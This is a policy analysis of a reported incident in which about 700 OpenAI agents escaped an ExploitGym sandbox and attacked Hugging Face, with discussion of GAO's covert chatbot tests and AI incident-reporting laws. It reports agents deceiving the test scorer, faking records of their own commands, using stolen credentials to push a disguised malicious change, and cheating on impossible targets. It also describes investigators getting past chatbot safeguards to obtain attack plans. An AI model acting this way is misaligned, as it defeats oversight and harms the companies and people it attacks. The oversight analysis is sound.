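At OpenAI's request, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined under a contract with METR. On 29 July, the reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six closely followed a plan METR had recently published for such investigations, and concerned the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in asking it.

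The reviewers expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After they pointed out gaps in their data, the company invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. They also learned on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work, and not a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, as they had thought.

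METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI let the reviewers use its models for free, and they used about $400,000 worth in six days. They used the models for the investigation itself, so the free access gave them little reason to be lenient. METR's need for future access is a more serious conflict of interest. In a footnote, the reviewers acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers. They say this concern affected some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their main conclusions.

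OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The reviewers had two safeguards. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they hadn't disclosed. They wrote that it had not. Readers can therefore see where most of the important gaps are, and a congressional committee could request the missing material.

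### What the reviewers could establish

To check how complete their transcripts were, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board and captured a little over 90% of the activity itself. This is good coverage of one week in July, and the table shows the conclusions they drew from it.

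| Question | Could the review answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents used the board? | Yes, approximately | The reviewers had nearly all the messages and most of the transcripts |
| What were the agents trying to achieve? | Mostly | The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, but AI did most of the reading |
| Did the agents conceal their actions? | In part | The reviewers found small-scale faking, but skilful faking might leave no trace |
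| Did ExploitGym contribute? | Yes | An estimated 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to exploit as instructed, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat |
| What happened before 7 July? | Barely | The reviewers saw one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the earlier message board |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | No | Outside the agreed scope |
| What did OpenAI's managers know? | No | OpenAI's own investigation and response were outside the scope |
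| Will OpenAI's repairs work? | No | Outside the agreed scope |

The review changed the public's idea of the attack's scale. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts its figure of 700 agents with the earlier assumption of one or two.

The reviewers' explanation of the agents' motives is less reliable than their count of the messages. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts in six days. The reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Its analysis also tended to favor the agent it was reading about. For example, one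 agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the three reviewers were relying on the model to report misconduct in which other copies of it had taken part. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have. They checked samples by hand, and say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor.

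The report is also less independent of OpenAI's own account than its separate publication suggests. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the outside assessment informed its analysis, and the reviewers relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details of the attack. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. A committee should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

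OpenAI also hired outside help on matters that METR and Redwood did not cover. It said in its July statement that external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping it confirm what the models had done inside its network and to Hugging Face and others. It is unclear whether CrowdStrike wrote a report. If it did, a committee investigating the compromise of OpenAI's own systems would have good reason to request it.

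### How fair were the criticisms?

OpenAI is not known to have responded directly to Greg Casar's complaints about the review, but the reviewers' account of their work partly addresses them. The reviewers asked for more data and received it, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and described the company as very forthcoming. Casar was right that they had not seen all the models' output, but the missing part was less than a tenth of the board activity in the week they studied.

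His objection to the dates is much stronger. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune gives it as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the reviewers examined, because nearly all their records date from 7 July or later. OpenAI told them it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for a study of how the attack developed, but they are a poor choice for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented it, because they leave out the warnings in May.

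Josh Hawley had objected that the reviewers could not query the main research model. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The precaution was sensible, but it ruled out the kind of rerun that led Anthropic to revise its own explanation. The encrypted model presumably still exists, and a committee could ask OpenAI to preserve it for a supervised test.

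A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States, and proposed making that access compulsory for incidents above a set level of severity. The board lets manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations because it needs their technical knowledge, but it can subpoena evidence and it writes the conclusions itself. An AI equivalent could work as closely with OpenAI's engineers as METR did without giving the company a veto over publication.

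METR's plan for a full investigation goes well beyond what it did at OpenAI. A short first investigation would establish the basic facts. A second would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause, which METR expects to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Judged by this plan, the six days in July and August were a successful first stage, but nobody is known to have begun the second.

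The reviewers could still speak publicly afterwards under these terms. METR's president testified to Hawley's subcommittee, and one of the investigators published a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Legislators can therefore invite the reviewers to explain their findings, but the reviewers cannot tell them about records that OpenAI never supplied.

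### Three plans for regular access

Proposals made that autumn would give outside reviewers access without requiring that a disaster happen first and that they then be invited. How useful the proposals would be to a legislature depends on who chooses the reviewers, what they may see and whom they may tell.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to match this at OpenAI. METR's team arrived at OpenAI more than a month after the alert of 27 June. An embedded evaluator might have seen the alert that day and asked why the test was continuing.

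Both pledges are voluntary, so each developer will have to agree to its evaluators and could end the arrangement. It is unclear whether the evaluators will be able to read incident tickets and staff messages as well as test the models. Neither company is known to have promised that evaluators may warn a victim or answer a committee's questions without the company's permission. The Australian committee's later phrase, "employee-like access", would help define what an evaluator may see. But employees usually sign confidentiality agreements, and an evaluator under similar terms could learn of a break-in and be unable to tell the affected organisation.

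The White House accord of 29 September provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it was voluntary. Financial auditing, the obvious model, has stronger legal backing. A listed American company chooses and pays its own auditor, but the law requires the audit and the company has to publish the auditor's opinion. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress also created a board to inspect the auditors. The accord has no comparable safeguards, and nobody can enforce it in court.

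It is also unclear how the companies will choose these auditors, what records they will open to them, and whether anyone outside will read the results. President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, so any findings the companies share may go to the executive branch, with no guarantee that Congress would receive them. In August, five Democratic senators had already complained about how little they knew of the administration's voluntary reviews of models before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the standards used to judge a model's national security risk as opaque.

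Amodei's legislative proposals of 30 November went further, because a developer could not simply withdraw from a mandatory independent audit as it could from a pledge. Illinois has its own audit requirement, but a federal law would give Congress an agency to question about the results.

The law would still need to define "independent." If developers could choose from a large pool of auditors, they might prefer the least demanding. An agency could prevent this by assigning the auditor or approving the developer's choice. Congress could also name its committees in the law as recipients of the audit report, with a confidential version for members and a public summary. Amodei's proposals are not known to settle these points, which matter as much as the duty to hold an audit. Legislators would have learned nothing about the events of July from a mandatory audit that covered only finished models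 and went only to the developer's board.

### GAO's covert test of public chatbots

GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* describes the office as the "audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress", so legislators can ask it directly to check something. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked it how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or cause economic harm. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the audit lasted from December 2025 to October 2026, with tests in the spring.

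An earlier GAO study relied much more on the companies. In 2024 the office interviewed eight developers about their safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. GAO noted in that study that published test results can be hard to interpret because there are no standards for evaluating models. This time the investigators posed as ordinary users and ran their own tests.

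GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because surveys and web traffic showed they were widely used. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four chatbots activated safeguards, such as refusing requests or removing information. The investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, they judged the resulting plans "largely viable" despite some factual errors.

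GAO withheld its prompts and methods and did not identify which chatbot had produced which result. It still had a "rigorous internal debate" about publishing the report, Kevin Walsh, who directs its information technology and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. GAO dated the 61-page report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

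### The companies' objections

An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) said GAO had tested "an older version of ChatGPT" months earlier, and that the company had since made considerable improvements. Google also noted that the tests used earlier models. The objection is fair for today's products, but the versions GAO tested were on sale at the time, and their safeguards failed.

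To support its objection, OpenAI submitted the requests behind 325 responses it had reviewed to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody independently verified this. The experiment also differs from GAO's test because it reused fixed requests. Human testers can change their approach when a model refuses, so a model that rejects last spring's requests might still comply with new ones. GAO could check this by repeating its test on the current version, again without warning.

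Anthropic made the more damaging criticism that GAO had not measured "uplift", meaning how much the chatbots helped compared with what a person could find without them. GAO could have given a second team the same 12 hours with only a search engine and compared the plans. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but considered any speed advantage outside its scope. It also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and could not rank the chatbots. OpenAI added that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from the investigators' own research. GAO had drawn on outside sources and its staff's experience to assemble the plans.

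GAO found that determined users could get past the safeguards on four popular chatbots, but its evidence does not show how much easier the chatbots would make a real attack. The finding that safeguards could fail is still useful to Congress, because the companies tell the public that they have them.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it considers paid American accounts like those GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). This might explain lighter moderation, but it is not very reassuring, since an attacker in the United States could also pay for a subscription.

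Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO would have good reason to share these details privately, as the developer needs to know which safeguard failed. GAO made no formal recommendations because it normally addresses these to government agencies, but it said it would send the report to congressional committees.

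### What a customer cannot see

A covert test does not need any company's consent because the investigator uses a product already on sale. The developer cannot choose the questions, supply a specially prepared model or edit the findings. It can close an account if it becomes suspicious. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended.

Working from outside the companies limits what GAO can learn. Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a mistake. The answer would be in the companies' internal records. GAO has broad rights to inspect federal agencies' files, but it generally needs a law, a contract or the company's agreement to inspect a private developer's. A customer also cannot tell whether a person reviewed a suspicious conversation or what the reviewer decided to do.

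Internal tests are even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, the same spring that GAO was testing the chatbots. An investigator using ChatGPT that day would have noticed nothing unusual. GAO could not have tested the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because it was never on sale.

GAO could get somewhat closer by testing commercial agents instead of chatbots. It could buy access to an agent, give it an impossible task in an isolated environment that GAO had built, and record whether the agent stayed within its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when it took part in the July attack, so such a test might have revealed some of the same tendencies. The test would still understate the risk of an internal evaluation, because OpenAI had switched off filters that protect the public version. METR's reviewers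 thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in January and has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks to security and critical infrastructure. As chair, she could commission another covert test from GAO and have the committee demand the developer's own test results for the same model, which customers cannot see. Senators could then ask why the company released the model if it had already recorded the failures GAO found, and would have reason to doubt its other tests if it had missed them.

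## Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report certain failures without being asked. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Only California's law therefore applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a state official said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

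### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large and small developers alike must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

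1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

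A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

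The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach logs or tell the organisation that its model broke into. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that California's separate data-breach law requires disclosure from the company that was hacked, which in July was Hugging Face.

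Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on a schedule they choose. This duty comes closest to what legislators wanted in 2026, because it applies before a model has any customers. But the law does not define internal use, and a developer could argue that testing a model is part of developing it rather than using it.

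The legislature will receive little of this in detail. Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to legislators after weighing trade secrets and security, but the clause that allows this does not mention risk summaries. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature an annual report with anonymised totals. If the first report records no incidents, legislators will not know whether none occurred or developers failed to report them.

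Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under the act if they don't. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

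### Employees who speak up

SB 53 forbids a developer to silence or punish certain employees who disclose evidence that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may take this evidence to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act does not list journalists, outside researchers or state legislators. Lawyers could dispute whether "a federal authority" includes a committee of Congress.

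The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on call when OpenAI's alert went off on 27 June would probably qualify, but a colleague who built spreadsheet tasks might not. The late amendments also removed contractors, so this part of the law would not protect staff at Irregular, which built the tests in which Anthropic's incidents occurred.

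Once a covered employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter. OpenAI's three dismissed safety researchers could invoke the new protection only if they were covered employees and had spoken to somebody on the list. OpenAI objected to their contact with a researcher at Redwood Research, which is not on the list.

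California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, is broader in that it protects any employee who testifies about a suspected violation of law before a public body holding an inquiry. But the employee must reasonably believe that somebody broke the law. If a sandbox escape is not a reportable incident, a developer that doesn't disclose it does not violate SB 53's reporting duty, and the employee would have to rely on some other suspected violation.

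### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. The laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report an incident and who checks its compliance.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning such facts |
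| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First anonymised report to the legislature | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

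As with Australia's planned duty, much depends on when the reporting period begins. A Californian developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until someone in authority understands what happened. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* removes much of the scope for that argument, because the period can begin once the company has the relevant facts, even if nobody has yet concluded that an incident occurred. The word "learning" still leaves some room for dispute, since a company can say that a fact known to one engineer was not known to the company.

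New York's new office can also write rules, and may consider requiring more information after an incident. It could therefore ask for a timeline or an alert history without waiting for another bill. Cal OES has no comparable power. The New York office may also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

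Illinois requires an annual audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a draft that included audits from 2030. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

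This would give an auditor a firmer right to records than METR's reviewers had at OpenAI, but for a different task, which is to check whether a developer has followed its published safety framework and the related transparency duties. The audit does not directly check whether the developer reported its incidents, because that duty is in another section of the act. However, the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so a good auditor could reach the same files that way. The developer then publishes the auditor's report with redactions, and the act guarantees state officials only the redacted version.

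California added two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to license private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. It is unclear whether either law changes what developers must report. A register could help developers find an auditor for Illinois, the only one of the three states that requires an annual audit.

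### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the break-in was arguably not reportable under the shared definition. METR later published findings that change part of that conclusion.

The reporting duties apply only to frontier models. OpenAI easily passes the revenue test for a large developer, but it is not known to have published how much computing power it used to train GPT-5.6 Sol or the research model. Both probably exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's law would also require the models to be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably qualify because OpenAI sold it to the public. The research model was never on sale, so whether it qualified would depend on where OpenAI had built and run it. Illinois sets no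 such condition on its reporting duty.

The break-in does not qualify as three of the four kinds of incident because it did not cause the required harm. Theft of weights and loss of control both require that someone was hurt, and nobody was, even if the agents' conduct looks like loss of control in the ordinary sense. The break-in also resembles a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it would have had to cost Hugging Face more than $1 billion. Neither company has published a figure, and nothing in the public accounts suggests damage on that scale.

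That leaves deception, where the law sets several conditions and the incident must meet all of them.

*Did the models use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?* In July the public could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything, but METR has since reported that they worked together to deceive the test's automated scorer and that some faked records of their own commands. This condition is probably met, unless a court decides that deception requires a kind of intent that software cannot have.

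*Did they do so to subvert its controls or monitoring?* The agents left their sandbox by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deceptive. Most of the deception was aimed at the scorer, which grades a test and does not confine the model. The state could argue that developers rely on test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so deceiving the scorer subverts a form of monitoring. The faked records would be stronger evidence if they had misled the staff or programs watching the agents, but OpenAI says no attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors see. Settling this question would require the unpublished transcripts and alert records.

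The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. ExploitGym was designed to test whether models could exploit weaknesses in software, so KQED read the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception would apply if OpenAI had planted a password and watched to see whether a model lied about using it. OpenAI's best counter-argument is that it had deliberately reduced the models' refusals to hack, as it acknowledged in its July statement, quoted by Common Dreams. But allowing a model to hack a test target does not mean inviting it to deceive the tester. The original task prompts, which OpenAI has not published, could settle whether the exception applies.

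*Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The case for reporting is stronger than they allow, because about 700 agents carried out an unsupervised attack on a real company, and OpenAI itself called the incident unprecedented. However, the law does not set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If OpenAI had already judged these models capable of such an attack, it could argue that the incident demonstrated nothing new. House members asked OpenAI how it had classified the models under its own safety framework, but it did not tell them.

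A reasonable lawyer could therefore advise OpenAI that SB 53 required a report or that it did not, and could have given much the same advice under the other two laws had they been in force. The case for reporting the Medicare portal breach is weaker, because no public information suggests that the agent was trying to deceive OpenAI. The case is also weaker for Anthropic's four incidents, which began with an internet connection left open by mistake.

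Even if the laws had clearly required OpenAI to report the incident, its reports would have added little information. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 23 July in New York or Illinois and by 4 August in California. It published its first account on 21 July, with more detail than any of the three laws would have required.

### What officials said

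Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly committee on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow was probably right about the categories that require harm. But he spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, so he could not have considered their evidence of deception. Cal OES is not known to have reconsidered since.

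It is not publicly known whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the secure portal that the agency has set up for reports from developers and the public. Hugging Face could have used it, though the agency is required to review only developers' reports.

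Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced his own investigation of the break-in. His view matters more than Snow's because only he can seek penalties. He does not need to prove that the incident was reportable, because SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework, which must cover internal use and the danger of a model getting round oversight. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber capability (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and since developers write their own frameworks, vague wording gives them a defence.

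Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the break-in would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required reports when a model acted without a user's request, with no need to prove deception. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could still have made their best argument, that it did not. The bill's annual audits might have made more difference, because an auditor could have asked about the agents' message board before July.

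OpenAI's leadership had opposed SB 1047, but Fortune (2026) reported that in late August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that the escapes disclosed by Anthropic and Meta had not triggered the law either. On 4 September Wiener and two legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called on the companies to agree a safety pact among themselves, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three had sponsored binding laws, but two of those laws were still months from taking effect and the third is not known to have produced a report.

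### Should developers report near misses?

Arnold and Llerena argue that current laws require a developer to report an event only after establishing that it was dangerous, even though the report is supposed to help the government work that out. If a model kills people or causes a billion dollars of damage, the government will know about it without a report. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as cyber operations, or expose a security failure.

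The timing of the summer's events supports requiring near-miss reports within 72 hours. When the alert went off on 27 June, agents had taken control of OpenAI's package service but had caused no harm outside the company. A near-miss law with a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report to the state by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began. California's 15-day deadline would have allowed the report to arrive as late as 12 July, while the attack was under way.

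An early report would have made someone at OpenAI write down what had happened and why the test was continuing. A legislator could later have obtained that document from a state agency, if the agency agreed to share it. The report alone would not have stopped the test, because none of the three state offices can order a developer to suspend a test.

Developers could reasonably object to the number of reports required, as they could to the British committee's plan. If every transcript that Anthropic's search flagged had counted as a near miss, the company would have had to file 9.2 million reports. A duty to report only containment failures would produce far fewer. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports for less urgent events, and a brief notice followed by a full account when staff are still containing the problem.

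Near-miss reports would also create a security risk, because they could describe unrepaired weaknesses and a state agency that collected them would become a target for hackers. The report of OpenAI's 5 July incident would have been due by 8 July, two days after the company told JFrog about the flaw in its software. If JFrog had not yet fixed the flaw, a thief who obtained the report could have used it against JFrog's other customers. The first notice could leave out the method, since the state needs to know that a model got past a boundary before it needs to know how. Keeping reports secret also has a drawback, because a report that only a few officials may read is of little use to a legislature.

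The most difficult objection is self-incrimination. A company cannot refuse to report on that ground, but its lawyers will worry about giving a prosecutor or a plaintiff an account of its mistakes. SB 53 does not bar the attorney general from using an incident report to seek a penalty. A developer may therefore interpret "discovery" narrowly, or avoid looking closely at its old transcripts.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA. If they report an unintentional breach within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives its penalties. An AI law could likewise protect prompt and honest reports, as Australia's review suggested, while still allowing the regulator to punish concealment. The protection should not cover the harm itself, or a developer could escape liability for a break-in by reporting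 it first.

### Could federal law displace the state laws?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them by order. Congress could override them, and under SB 53's own terms, federal law would prevail. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. No later statute or court ruling is known to have displaced any of the three states' laws.

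Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* considers federal legislation unlikely in the near term and says the three states have effectively created a national standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has good reason to follow the strictest reporting deadline, so the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois may matter more in practice than California's 15 days.

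All three laws also let a developer meet its state reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted and the state approves it. Illinois would approve only a federal rule that also required independent audits. New York would require a copy of every report the developer sent to the federal government. California would not require copies, so its legislators might have to ask a federal agency about a company based in their own state.

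## The European Parliament and the Commission's powers over developers

In the European Union, the power to order frontier developers to hand over records belongs to the European Commission, the Union's executive. The European Parliament helped write the law behind this power, the AI Act of 2024, but has no such power. A member who wants to know why OpenAI restarted its tests in July can ask the Commission or invite OpenAI to explain, but the Commission may not know and OpenAI may decline the invitation.

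The EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI before the American states did. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had made it compulsory by July 2025.

### What developers owe the Commission

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to look for weaknesses, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

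The remaining duty, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not rule out using the report in an investigation.

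These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | They must help it judge whether the developer complies with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, if necessary with access to source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
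| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

An Article 91 request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A regulation in force since 10 August, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers the technical means of access for evaluations and the choice of independent experts. It also lets a company respond in writing to preliminary findings. The Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential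 channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

The Commission can fine a developer without a court order, though the developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Senator Josh Hawley would need a Senate vote and then a court order to enforce a subpoena. The maximum fine for a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

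### How quickly a developer must report

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines. Independent experts wrote the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement |
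|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

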